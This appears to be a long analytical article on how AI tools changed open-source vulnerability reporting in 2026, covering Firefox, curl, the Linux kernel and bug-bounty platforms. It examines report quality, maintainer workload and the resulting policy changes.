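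Other readers asked how many of the bugs an attacker could exploit in practice. Mozilla answered that a high rating did not necessarily mean a practical attack existed. A flaw in the JavaScript engine, for example, might let an attacker run code, but only inside the sandbox, so the attacker would usually need more flaws. The operating system adds obstacles, such as placing parts of a program at unpredictable memory addresses. Grinstead had similarly told Axios in March that an attacker would have had to combine the 22 earlier flaws with others.

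The 180 high-severity bugs were therefore not 180 separate ways to take over a computer. Mozilla generally doesn't build attacks to test its ratings, so nobody can say how many of the bugs would have been useful to an attacker.

Some critics also noticed the wording "some of these bugs showed evidence of memory corruption" in the rollup entries, and took it to mean that most did not. A Mozilla employee replied in an online discussion that Mozilla had used the same sentence for years, and that almost all the bugs Mythos found did show such evidence.

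One Mozilla engineer accepted that not all 271 bugs were exploitable, but argued that Mozilla had applied the same standard for years, so any inflation in the April figure would also affect the earlier ones. This is a good answer to the suggestion that Mozilla created the increase by calling ordinary bugs vulnerabilities, but it does not show that Firefox users became safer in proportion to the number of fixes. Attackers need particular kinds of flaws to build a chain of exploits, so fixing one they would have used matters more than fixing dozens they would not.

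### The defences that held

After outside researchers reported earlier escapes that used prototype pollution, Mozilla changed the design to freeze shared JavaScript objects instead of repairing each flaw separately. This change stopped the models' many attempts at prototype pollution. Mozilla's engineers wrote that watching those attempts fail was even more rewarding than finding and fixing more bugs.

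Defenders rarely get such direct evidence that a precaution works, because attackers don't usually report their failures. Here, the harness logged the failed attempts. Mozilla did not publish how many there were, and a more capable model might still find a way around the freeze. But the result shows an advantage of changing the design instead of only fixing known bugs, since the freeze also blocked attacks through mistakes that nobody had found yet.

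One of the twelve reports describes a way to escape RLBox, which Firefox uses to isolate code from outside libraries so that a flaw in one library does not endanger the rest of the process. Firefox has to check any value that comes from the isolated code before using it, and the escape exploits a weakness in how Firefox verified values as it copied them. Correcting a check that several libraries share may protect all of them at once.

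Mozilla has also tried to prevent memory errors by writing new parts of Firefox in Rust, a language designed to rule out many of them. Holley wrote that Mozilla could not stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++ code, and that Rust prevents only certain kinds of vulnerabilities, though very common ones. An LWN reader wondered whether AI now weakened the case for such languages, and asked how much Rust's automatic checking adds if a model can find nearly all the security bugs in a C program.

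Another reader, josh, thought that AI strengthened the case because, once similar models are widely available, attackers will need much less time to find a flaw after a program is released. Preventing whole classes of flaws in advance therefore becomes more valuable. The failed prototype attacks support this view, since the freeze was in place before the models began searching. A third reader, wtarreau, objected that the new tools could also find complex logic errors, which can occur in any language. The wallpaper bug, which came from misplaced trust, is an example.

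## March to August 2026: whether other projects saw the same improvement

Mozilla's own engineers searched its code with a model that few others could use. The curl project still relied mostly on reports from outsiders, but these also improved sharply in the spring of 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, dated the change to March, when curl returned to HackerOne, and wrote on 22 April that "the slop situation is not a problem anymore."

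Reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, and the team was confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities. Stenberg thought almost every reporter now used AI, based on the wording and on duplicates that matched more closely than two people's independent reports would.

| Period | Reports per week | Share confirmed | Vulnerabilities per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.6 | 12.8% | 0.9 |
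| 2025 | 3.5 | 6.6% | 1.0 |
| March and April 2026 | about 7 | 15–16% | about 5 |

The last row is an estimate based on Stenberg's statements, but it fits his other numbers. He expected to announce at least six vulnerabilities with the release at the end of April, and perhaps 50 over the whole year.

Curl's confirmation rate had been higher than this in every year from 2021 to 2023, but the project had never received so many reports while confirming a similar share of them.

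The rate is also based on few cases. At one report a day, curl received about fifty between 1 March and 22 April, so 15–16% means roughly eight vulnerabilities. Deciding one case differently would change the rate by about two percentage points. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, described the team confirming a seventh vulnerability for the coming release, then deciding that it was "just a bug".

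Many other reports described ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026) later put their average share at about 43% for the earlier part of the year. Together with the vulnerabilities, that means nearly 60% of reports pointed to a real defect, compared with about a third in the bounty's first years. (The two percentages cover slightly different periods, so the sum is rough.)

The other 40% or so were neither. Slop could still have disappeared, because a report can describe curl's behaviour correctly and still be wrong to call it a defect. In his email of 11 April, Stenberg wrote that several recent reports had turned out to concern unclear documentation. The team still had to assess them, but it no longer had to search for functions that didn't exist.

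In a later post, *ignore the slop*, Stenberg noted that reporters now often supplied good test cases. Making one used to be a complicated part of their work, he wrote, but now took "just a prompt or two". Test cases had set Anthropic's February reports to Mozilla apart from slop, and curl was now getting them from strangers. Stenberg wrote that the AI tools were still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug and at rating severity, but that human reporters were too.

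### The poll and the Linux kernel

In April, Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other open-source projects were seeing the same trend. More than twenty had said yes by 11 April. His post of 22 April lists 27 projects besides curl, including Firefox, Python, Django, git, Wireshark and the Linux kernel.

Stenberg called the poll "totally unscientific". His followers had probably read about curl's experience before they answered, and maintainers who had noticed no change had less reason to reply. He listed only the projects that agreed and gave no numbers. The poll is good evidence that curl was not a special case, but it can't show how common the improvement was.

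In 2025 the Linux kernel security team was receiving about one AI-hallucinated report a week, according to Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer quoted in LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025). He thought this was "not bad overall" compared with other projects.

In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced, Willy Tarreau, who leads HAProxy and also works on the kernel, said the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. Over the past year this rose to about ten a week, an increase he attributed entirely to slop. Since the start of 2026, the list had received five to ten a day. Most of these were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

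Tarreau's numbers imply about seven slop reports a week, far more than the one a week Kroah-Hartman estimated. They may have been thinking of different months, or Tarreau may have included bad reports that weren't entirely made up. Both were estimating from memory, but these differences are small compared with the rise to 35 or more reports a week.

In March a security researcher posting as hanno (2026), who admitted to a bias towards stories of AI failing, explained why he had changed his mind. Anthropic's Firefox results had not impressed him much, because he thought a team of top security people with unlimited money could also find many bugs in Firefox. But then good reports began appearing everywhere, and he was running out of reasons to doubt the AI tools. Kroah-Hartman replied, "It is real," and Stenberg agreed.

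A maintainer of systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, said in the same discussion that the quality of its reports had "skyrocketed" in late 2025. But he said the models didn't understand complicated security rules and often reported real bugs that weren't security issues. The kernel had this problem too. In *Documentation*, a change he proposed to the kernel's instructions in May, Tarreau (2026) wrote that most of the additional reports belonged in the ordinary bug process.

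That month, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained that AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes him blaming "enormous duplication" by people who found the same things with the same tools. His complaint was very different from Stenberg's in 2025. Frequent duplicates suggest that the flaws are real, because two people are unlikely to invent the same one on the same day.

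### Where the slop continued

On the day Stenberg declared curl's slop problem over, Nextcloud said slop had led it to stop paying bounties. Nextcloud makes open-source software for storing and sharing files. Its programme runs on HackerOne, like curl's, and on 13 April it still offered up to $10,000 for a critical flaw. On 21 April Nextcloud changed its policy to say it had discontinued the rewards. The next day it called this a temporary suspension, "due to the large amount of AI-generated illegitimate reports".

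Nextcloud did not say how many such reports it had received. It hoped to pay again once it could reliably filter them. Meanwhile, it would accept only problems that reporters had reproduced themselves and could prove with screenshots. A screenshot is weaker evidence than a test case because the maintainer can't run it.

Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes for other organisations, reported a much larger increase. It wrote that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks, not counting legitimate reports that researchers had produced in the traditional way. In *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation*, it later attributed the growth "almost entirely" to low-quality submissions, many of which had thin evidence and text that followed a template.

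Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, which draws on a Financial Times story, says that submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March. But Bugcrowd published its post on 10 March, so most of those three weeks must have been in February.

Bugcrowd also wrote about queues, which can grow much faster than submissions. Suppose a company receives and handles 100 reports a day and has 500 waiting. If submissions rise 80%, to 180 a day, and its staff can't work faster, the queue reaches 2,180 after three weeks, an increase of 336%. The number of reports sent to Bugcrowd may therefore have risen by much less than the headlines suggest.

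Bugcrowd's investigation found beginners who let AI agents write reports without checking them, and automated systems that sent reports in bulk. It also linked some accounts to security organisations training AI systems. These accounts sent vague reports under several names and apparently used Bugcrowd's verdicts to teach a model which findings were valid. Rejections are also useful for this training, so refusing to pay would do little to deter these senders. Bugcrowd responded with permanent bans for this practice and identity checks for anyone who had sent ten invalid reports.

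Apple may also stop processing a person's reports for 180 days if they repeatedly send ineligible ones, including AI findings without proper validation. After more than two such pauses, it may permanently remove the person from its bounty programme. Apple says it does this because investigating these reports can delay its response to serious flaws.

Apple makes an exception for a suspended researcher who can prove the flaw, for example by capturing a "target flag". Apple places these markers in its systems so researchers can show how far an attack got. Like an AddressSanitizer crash, a captured flag lets Apple check a claim without judging a written argument.

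In August Apple confirmed that it had also limited how many reports one researcher could have open at a time. The limit delayed at least one real finding. According to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026), the security startup Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks. One could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac, but Bynario couldn't submit it because it had reached its limit after five reports that year. Apple later contacted the company and began reviewing its findings. Researchers can ask for a higher limit, which should help those who already have a good record.

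Apple was also receiving good AI findings at the time. Its iOS 26.6 update fixed almost 90 vulnerabilities, some of which Apple credited to Claude and OpenAI's Codex Security. So the dispute is mostly about what share of reports are valid, and the broadest figures on this come from HackerOne. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* (Rice, 2026) reports that HackerOne's platform received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier. The share that described valid, exploitable vulnerabilities had stayed at roughly 25%.

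Alex Rice, a co-founder of HackerOne, argued from this that the surge was not just noise, and warned that organisations were not fixing the additional flaws fast enough. But because the share stayed at 25%, the other reports also grew by 76%. On these figures, they rose from about 20,000 a month to about 35,000, though some of them will have been duplicates or ordinary bugs. Curl's confirmation rate, by contrast, more than doubled.

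### Better tools, no payments or a filter?

When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". His answer is an overstatement, because curl had ended its bounty and changed reporting platforms twice in the weeks before the improvement.

These changes could have removed bad reports, and ending the payments may well have driven away some careless senders, but it is hard to see how they could have produced good reports. If curl had kept receiving reports of 12 real vulnerabilities a year, as in 2025, and lost only bad reports, the total would have had to fall to about 77 a year for 15–16% of them to be real. Instead, curl was on course for about 360 reports and more than four times as many real vulnerabilities as in 2025.

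Mozilla still paid for Firefox bugs and saw outside reports improve, so a project didn't have to stop paying to get better reports. But Nextcloud, Apple and Bugcrowd's customers, who were the ones still complaining of slop, also offered rewards. Payments probably attract careless senders wherever a convincing report is easy to produce.

HackerOne's filtering is a weaker explanation, even though Stenberg dated the change to curl's return to HackerOne and the company uses an AI system to classify and check incoming reports. Stenberg said in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* that HackerOne had done "basically nothing new that could explain this", and that many projects outside HackerOne had seen the same improvement. The kernel's security list is one of them. Nextcloud used HackerOne too, and still had so much slop that it stopped paying.

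Filtering may have helped some projects. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, received over 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, more than its security team could handle. In *HackerOne Signal requirement*, Node.js announced that reporters would need a minimum score based on their earlier reports, though newcomers could still send a few. A Node.js maintainer later agreed with Stenberg that reports had improved, but the new rule could account for part of the improvement.

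Better tools best explain the increase in good reports, but Mythos can't have started it. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations. By then, reports had already improved at systemd in late 2025, at the kernel from January and at curl in March. Stenberg was still waiting for access in late April. Most reporters must have been using publicly available models and tools, which would also explain why so many found the same bugs.

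The dates do not show which tools mattered, and reporters rarely told curl what they had used. A stronger public model, a better harness around an old model, or a habit of testing findings before sending them would each make reports more accurate at about the same time. More people may also have started looking for bugs, perhaps encouraged by the Firefox results Anthropic published in early March.

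It is also unclear why the same tools left other programmes with so much slop. One possible reason is that claims sent to those programmes are harder to test. Anyone can download and build curl, Firefox or the Linux kernel, then have an AI agent try to make it crash. Bugcrowd's investigation describes senders aiming AI systems at live targets, where they may not be able to see the code. Nextcloud is most interested in flaws that give attackers more permissions than they should have, which need not cause a crash. If this explanation is right, slop should persist longest where false claims are hardest to test. But the other programmes also offered money, and the available figures don't separate the two factors.

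### Mythos scans curl

Anthropic offered Mythos to open-source projects through Project Glasswing, and Stenberg accepted. He signed a contract but did not get access. Stenberg writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that someone who already had the model then offered to scan curl for him. He does not name the person, but thanks Anthropic and Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project arranging access, for their help.

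The results arrived on 6 May. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg found the word "confirmed" amusing, since only the AI had confirmed them. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and considered another an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives that pointed to shortcomings already described in curl's documentation.

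One in five seems low compared with Mozilla's results, but the method was also different. According to the notes that accompanied the scan, AI agents read files and then checked each suspected flaw against the source code again. The notes don't mention running curl to see whether the flaws were real, as Mozilla's harness does with Firefox. Running it would probably not have removed the three false positives, though. If the documentation described those shortcomings correctly, a test would have shown curl behaving as the AI had reported, and the AI would still have been wrong to call that behavior a vulnerability.

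The scan did better on ordinary bugs. It described about twenty, with "barely any false positives", and the team began fixing those it agreed with. The scan found no memory errors, the kind of flaw that made up most of Mozilla's list.

On 11 May, Stenberg wrote that the "big hype" around Mythos had so far been "primarily marketing" and that he saw no evidence that it found more or better problems than earlier tools. Over the previous eight to ten months, tools including ZeroPath, Aisle's system and Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl. Probably a dozen or more of their findings were confirmed vulnerabilities.

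He acknowledged that the comparison was unfair to Mythos. Earlier tools had found the easier bugs, which curl fixed before the Mythos scan. Those tools had also had months to find bugs, while Mythos had one scan. He allowed that Mythos might be a little better than those tools, or much better on other programs. He remained enthusiastic about AI code analysis and wanted more scans with Mythos and other models.

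Many people replied that curl was one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so there was little left for Mythos to find. The scan's notes included a prediction that little would be found in the most heavily used parts of the code. On 26 May Stenberg answered that this was perhaps true, and the result of decades of work, but that curl still had security problems.

He had good evidence for this. Halfway through the release cycle, curl had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities that it would announce with the next release. The one Mythos found was due to be announced then too, so the other eleven presumably came from elsewhere. curl may have fixed a few of them before the scan, but it is unlikely to have fixed all eleven by then. Mythos therefore probably missed several flaws that people with other tools found within weeks. However, those people could make many attempts with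 different approaches, while the scan was a single attempt. The result suggests that one pass with Mythos is not enough, but we can infer less from it about what the model could find with a system like Mozilla's.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos's hacking abilities in June 2026. Its review, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. Mythos was much better than earlier models at turning a known flaw into a working attack, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether it was also much better at finding flaws. Organisations in Project Glasswing had reported a surge of vulnerabilities, but they were also spending much more on the search.

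Stenberg's verdict is compatible with this review. The curl scan looked for flaws but did not build attacks, so it could not have revealed the improvement that Epoch AI considered real. The UK government's AI Security Institute also found the clearest gains in attacks, especially simulated, multi-step ones. Mozilla's 271 bugs remain the strongest evidence in the model's favour for finding flaws. However, they have the same weakness as the Glasswing figures, because Mozilla put far more work into its search than anyone put into the curl scan.

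## May to December 2026: accurate reports in numbers maintainers cannot handle

A false report needs no more work once a maintainer has refuted it, but after a true one is confirmed, someone still has to write the fix and, if the flaw is a vulnerability, an advisory. In November 2026 an automated scan by Anthropic flagged 45 suspected vulnerabilities in curl, 41 of which pointed to real problems. Eleven of those problems were still unfixed when Stenberg described the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

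By that month curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Its bug bounty had produced 12 in 2025 and 87 over its almost seven years. A single release in October fixed 22, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* a week before it shipped.

Stenberg attributed 14 of the 81 curl flaws, or 17%, to mistakes that a memory-safe language such as Rust would probably have prevented. At Mozilla, most of the AI findings were memory errors, which AddressSanitizer can confirm in one run. For most of curl's flaws, a test can show what the program does, but a person has to decide whether that behaviour is wrong and whether it could hurt anyone.

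### More than one report a day

On 26 May Stenberg wrote that security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate, or more than one a day. At the three person-hours per report assumed earlier, one report a day takes 21 hours a week before anyone starts on a fix.

He was spending almost all his days on the list. He had long worked about 50 hours a week on curl and was now working more than ever. His wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time. He thought he might soon have to cut them, and he also worried about his colleagues.

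The team tried to handle reports as fast as they came in, because even a small shortfall adds up. A team that can handle six reports a week but receives seven will have 26 waiting after half a year, and any of them might be serious. Stenberg wrote that having such a list "takes a mental toll".

Few of the flaws were dangerous. The curl team had rated every vulnerability since October 2023 low or medium severity. But the team can't know that a report is minor until someone has assessed it.

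Some people told Stenberg to ignore anything made with AI. He answered that this would leave users exposed to real vulnerabilities. An open-source project usually has no legal duty to fix its flaws, but Stenberg and a few colleagues sell support for curl, and their customers pay partly for secure releases. In May he had asked companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers, though he didn't expect much to change.

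### The July pause

curl then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. As Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026), the HackerOne form would close on 1 July and reopen on the morning of 3 August, and the team would ignore reports sent by email. People could still report ordinary bugs and propose changes on GitHub. Customers with support contracts would get their usual service, but anyone else with an emergency would have to wait until August.

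The CVE system's rules were one obstacle. curl is a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that may assign CVEs for its own software, and such organisations must respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg replied that the body above curl in the system could assign CVEs in an emergency, though it never had to.

He described the pause as "fine". He believed one report had reached his private address, and he ignored it. Within days the maintainers felt relieved. They reviewed features that had been waiting, improved the documentation and returned to code they had neglected. Several other projects took breaks too.

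No company bought a support contract to keep its access to the team in July, so Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. A month may also be too short for most companies to notice a pause and sign a contract.

He was also on security teams at other projects, where reports had barely slowed over the summer, so he saw a risk that curl would get a backlog in August, with more duplicates than usual. The number of security fixes in each curl release gives some idea of what followed. The project's running totals imply about 18 in the June release. The September release, whose ten-week cycle included July, had nine, and the October release had 22.

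A backlog or a single audit could explain that rise. Aisle, whose AI system had been finding problems in curl since 2025, announced that one audit had led to 24 CVEs and that 18 of them were shipping that day, apparently 14 October, when curl released its 22 fixes.

Aisle had found 35 published curl vulnerabilities by then, more than any other group or person, but Stenberg described only good experiences with the company. Its employees had written several dozen changes to curl, doing some of the work that other reporters leave to the maintainers.

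### The serious flaw reported in September

On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a use-after-free in curl's uploads over HTTP/2, a version of the web's transfer protocol that can run several transfers over one connection. curl could keep using its record of an upload after the application had freed the memory holding it. In the worst case, a malicious server receiving the upload could run its own code on the sender's computer. The flaw is now known as CVE-2026-92392.

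curl's security team confirmed the vulnerability within hours and rated it high, the first such rating since October 2023. The team did not rate it critical because an attack would require several unlikely conditions at once and would most likely just crash curl. The team shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six and shipped the fix on 14 October.

Stenberg called the report and its reproduction "awesome". They included a Docker image, which packages a program with everything it needs so that others can run it under the same conditions. A failed test would therefore have been much easier to interpret than one for the false HTTP/3 report of May 2025.

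Tong had used OSS Scanner, a new Anthropic service that looks for vulnerabilities in important open-source projects. The finding is a strong argument against ignoring AI reports, even if nearly all of them concern minor flaws. It also shows the risk of the July pause, when a similar report would have had to wait until August.

curl has been changing its design to make such errors less likely. Where the code used to store the memory address of a transfer's record, it now increasingly stores an identifier and looks up the record when needed. This is slightly slower, but a leftover identifier is less dangerous than a leftover address.

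### Minor vulnerabilities in public

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities as public issues on GitHub. Reports of high and critical ones stay private on HackerOne. Reporters who are unsure can start on HackerOne, where the team will ask them to resubmit the report publicly if it considers the flaw minor. According to Stenberg, the team could quickly see that more than 90% of submissions in the last few years were below high severity.

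He described the rule as a way for an overloaded team to survive. A public report takes as much work as a private one, but more people can share the work. Outsiders can help assess the claim, write the fix and find which versions have the flaw. Linux distributors can also track fixes earlier.

Stenberg had also noticed that whenever curl announced vulnerabilities and their fixes, many researchers ran AI tools on the fixes to look for omissions and similar mistakes. If those researchers can see a fix earlier, curl may be able to correct such mistakes before the release.

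Attackers can read the public reports too. For a high-severity flaw, curl's policy keeps the fix in a private branch until at most 48 hours before the release. A minor flaw is now public as soon as someone reports it, though the release with the fix may be weeks away. Stenberg acknowledged that this gives attackers slightly more time to attack users. He saw no way to avoid it, so he limited the rule to minor flaws.

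Secrecy is less valuable because attackers with similar AI tools could probably find many of these flaws anyway, but a public report with a working test case still saves them the work of finding the flaw. Mozilla, with a much larger staff, has kept its reports private until most users have the update, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer.

Some people also worried that a researcher might mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and publish it. Stenberg thought this unlikely because he had hardly ever seen a researcher understate a problem. Even before the rule, anyone could have posted a serious flaw in public.

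The curl team has become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. It had considered dismissing low-severity vulnerabilities altogether, but reporters can appeal within the CVE system, and if the team refuses an identifier for a real vulnerability, someone else will assign one.

This creates a possible conflict of interest, since the team avoids writing an advisory each time it calls something an ordinary bug. The public tracker is a partial check, because the maintainers label each claim there as under assessment, then as low, medium or not a vulnerability, and anyone can argue for a different label.

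### Forty-five claims from one scan

OSS Scanner soon gave the new rule a large test. In late October Max Dymond, a curl maintainer, applied for the project to join the service. Its model is OSS-Fuzz, which continuously fuzzes open-source programs, but Anthropic searches with AI. (Tong had used the scanner on curl before the project joined.)

On 5 November curl received an automated email from Anthropic disclosing 45 vulnerabilities, one supposedly of medium severity and the rest low. Each came with a way to reproduce it, and many had a proposed patch. Anthropic also sent 23 findings it classed as ordinary bugs, which curl had not yet examined when Stenberg published the results. Stenberg spread the submissions to GitHub over several days to ease the load on his colleagues.

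| curl's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all rated low | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Backwards | 1 | 2% |
| Total | 45 | 100% |

Vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs together make up 91% of the scanner's findings, compared with nearly 60% of curl's reports from earlier in the year. The scanner was therefore much better than the average reporter at finding real problems, but it far too often labeled ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities.

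The low share of vulnerabilities is weaker evidence against the scanner than it looks. At the spring rate of 15–16%, curl would have confirmed seven vulnerabilities, only two more than it did. Curl had also raised its threshold for counting a bug as a vulnerability since the spring, so it might have accepted some of the 36 ordinary bugs as low-severity vulnerabilities earlier in the year.

The backwards finding shows the risk of applying AI-suggested fixes without understanding them. The AI had reported correct code in curl as a vulnerability and recommended replacing it with code that would have introduced the flaw it described. A few of the other patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long explanation and then write the fix.

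Users had never run into most of these problems, which Stenberg called more theoretical than the ones people normally report. He was glad to learn of the bugs, but thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the scans kept producing such trivial findings. Leaving might not reduce the work much, though. He had noted that other people with capable AI tools would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately. curl would then get the reports from many senders, probably with duplicates, instead of in one organised batch.

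### The remaining noise

In the autumn, Stenberg wrote that all of the hundreds of reports curl had received over the previous few months involved AI to some extent. He no longer called them slop, because they were typically accurate, but the team now lost time to accurate reports of things that hardly mattered.

Many reports described a sequence of steps or a combination of options that nobody is likely to use. libcurl, the library through which other programs use curl, had 312 options for configuring a transfer in September. That allows 48,516 pairs and about five million groups of three, before counting the values each option can take. An AI tool can keep trying such combinations indefinitely, and some will behave in ways the documentation doesn't clearly describe.

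In other cases the misbehaviour happens every time, so a developer who wrote a program that way would notice it at once. Under curl's policy, a problem that basic testing would probably reveal is unlikely to be rated above low severity.

If curl calls such a problem a vulnerability, its users get extra work too. Companies run scanners that search their computers for software with known CVEs, and somebody has to deal with each warning. In the summer of 2026, IT staff at a large US power infrastructure company asked for help with an outdated copy of libcurl that their scanner had found in a Windows system folder. Stenberg told them that another application had installed it and that only the maker of that copy could safely update it. A CVE for a flaw that nobody would ever trigger can cause the same trouble without protecting anyone.

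Stenberg also complained that the reports ran to hundreds of lines and often repeated themselves, however simple the problem. He preferred reports in which a person first explained the problem in a short paragraph. curl's policy now asks reporters to write briefly in their own "human voice" and not to paste in long AI explanations. This complaint is milder than the one about slop, but long reports slow triage even when everything in them is true.

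Duplicates are harder to measure, since curl has published no count of them. Mozilla had noticed an increase by March. curl's public tracker may reduce duplicates, because reporters can now check whether someone has already posted the same minor flaw. On HackerOne, they couldn't see one another's open reports.

### A hundred people at Mozilla

Mozilla had far more people to handle its findings. Mozilla wrote in its May post that over 100 people had contributed code to the effort, while others ran the pipeline, did triage, tested fixes and managed releases. Even so, it described "long days over the last few months".

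From February to April, Mozilla shipped 560 security fixes, or fewer than six for each of those 100 people. In 2026, curl confirmed 81 vulnerabilities, or almost twelve for each of the seven people on its 2025 security team. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and other contributors also write fixes for curl. But it may explain why curl needed a month off while Mozilla could keep going.

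In May Mozilla was also planning to scan each patch as developers added it to Firefox, to find more bugs before they reached users. It expected this to work at least as well as searching file by file. A bug caught as the patch is added needs no advisory, and the developer who made the mistake still remembers the code.

curl already had AI tools reviewing proposed changes. They had not replaced human reviewers, whom Stenberg still considered much better. But after the people could find nothing more in a complicated change, the tools often found another problem or two. They were sometimes wrong, and the developers could then easily dismiss the comment. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) recalled the hundreds of bugs found with Mythos but did not mention progress on scanning patches.

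### The proposal to halve some rewards

In March Mozilla had made a test case a condition of its bug bounty. Language models soon made test cases easier to produce as well. On 4 June, in *Bug Bounty Policy Changes*, the contributor tomrittervg (2026) proposed halving the payments for memory corruption. The stated reason was that better detection techniques had made these flaws easier to find. The cut would also apply to anything that a Firefox build with AddressSanitizer could detect.

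One reviewer, mozfreddyb, wanted to adopt the change as soon as possible and asked whether to call it temporary. Another, dveditz, objected that it would halve the reward for most ordinary high-severity bugs and might discourage people from looking for them. He thought Mozilla should pay less for a bare memory error, but restore the full amount if the test case showed that an attacker could control the result. He was more bothered by vague AI-written text that left the team working out what the reporter was claiming than by clear AddressSanitizer reports, which he did not want to discourage.

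Mozilla's current terms do not include the half rate. The table compares the reward ranges before the proposal, in Mozilla's draft, and in the current terms.

| Flaw | Before | June proposal | Current terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox escape through memory corruption | $18,000–20,000 | $8,000–10,000 | up to $20,000 |
| Other high-severity memory corruption | $3,000–5,000 | $1,500–2,500 | up to $3,000 |
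| Ordinary high-severity flaw of another kind | $3,000–5,000 | $3,000–5,000 | up to $3,000 |

So Mozilla kept the top reward for sandbox escapes but cut the maximum for ordinary high-severity flaws by 40%. It also dropped the minimum amounts, as dveditz had suggested for the larger rewards, because they led to arguments with reporters whose findings only partly fitted a category.

The cut also applies to flaws that do not involve memory, for which the June proposal would have kept payments the same. Mozilla's own system finds these flaws less easily, so outside help with them is probably worth more. Mozilla can still pay more for a good report than for a poor one, but only up to the reduced maximum.

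It also ended a separate reward for static-analysis checkers, small programs that search Firefox's code for a particular kind of mistake. In April it had already changed the expected payment to between $500 and $5,000 because AI had made such checkers much easier to write.

Google also changed its rewards for Chrome. SecurityWeek reported that payments for individual bugs might fall, but that Google expected its total payments for 2026 to exceed the record $17.1 million it had paid in 2025.

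### Firefox fixes after May

Mozilla has not published another monthly breakdown like the one for April, so the later figures come mostly from individual releases. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 153* (2026), an advisory of 21 July, lists 63 CVEs. Sixty are for single flaws, nearly all credited to people outside Mozilla. The other three cover an unstated number of memory errors, found largely by Mozilla's own staff.

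That one release had more outside reports than the 41 Mozilla counted in all of April. About half of the 60 concern problems such as bypassed protections, leaked information or failures to keep websites apart. Mozilla's engineers, like curl's, have to judge many flaws of this kind individually.

In late September, Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026) reported 76 vulnerabilities in Firefox and described almost half as critical, which probably means "high" on Mozilla's own scale. Firefox 158 fixed 77 flaws in mid-October, according to eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026). Firefox 159 fixed 167 two weeks later, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026).

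TecStudio's headline credits OpenAI's AI with finding all 167. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI itself spoke of 81 Firefox vulnerabilities, for which it had sent Mozilla suggested fixes. Even if that release included all 81, they would be less than half of the 167.

The increase from 77 to 167 may also reflect a change in how Mozilla counts. Braun and Kerschbaumer wrote on 2 November that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory error its staff find, where it used to group them under one CVE. It made the change because the rules for CVEs may change. Under the new system, the three grouped entries for Firefox 150 would have been 316 separate entries.

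Mozilla has also released new versions of Firefox more often since September. This gets fixes to users sooner but spreads them over more releases, so a count for one release covers less time than it did in April.

Adding up the releases in a month avoids the second problem. If both October counts are right, Mozilla listed 244 fixes that month, about eleven times its monthly average for 2025 and a little over half of April's 423. The true number could be higher if Firefox 158 still had grouped entries. Six months after the release with the 271 Mythos bugs, Mozilla was still fixing far more security bugs than before the AI search began.
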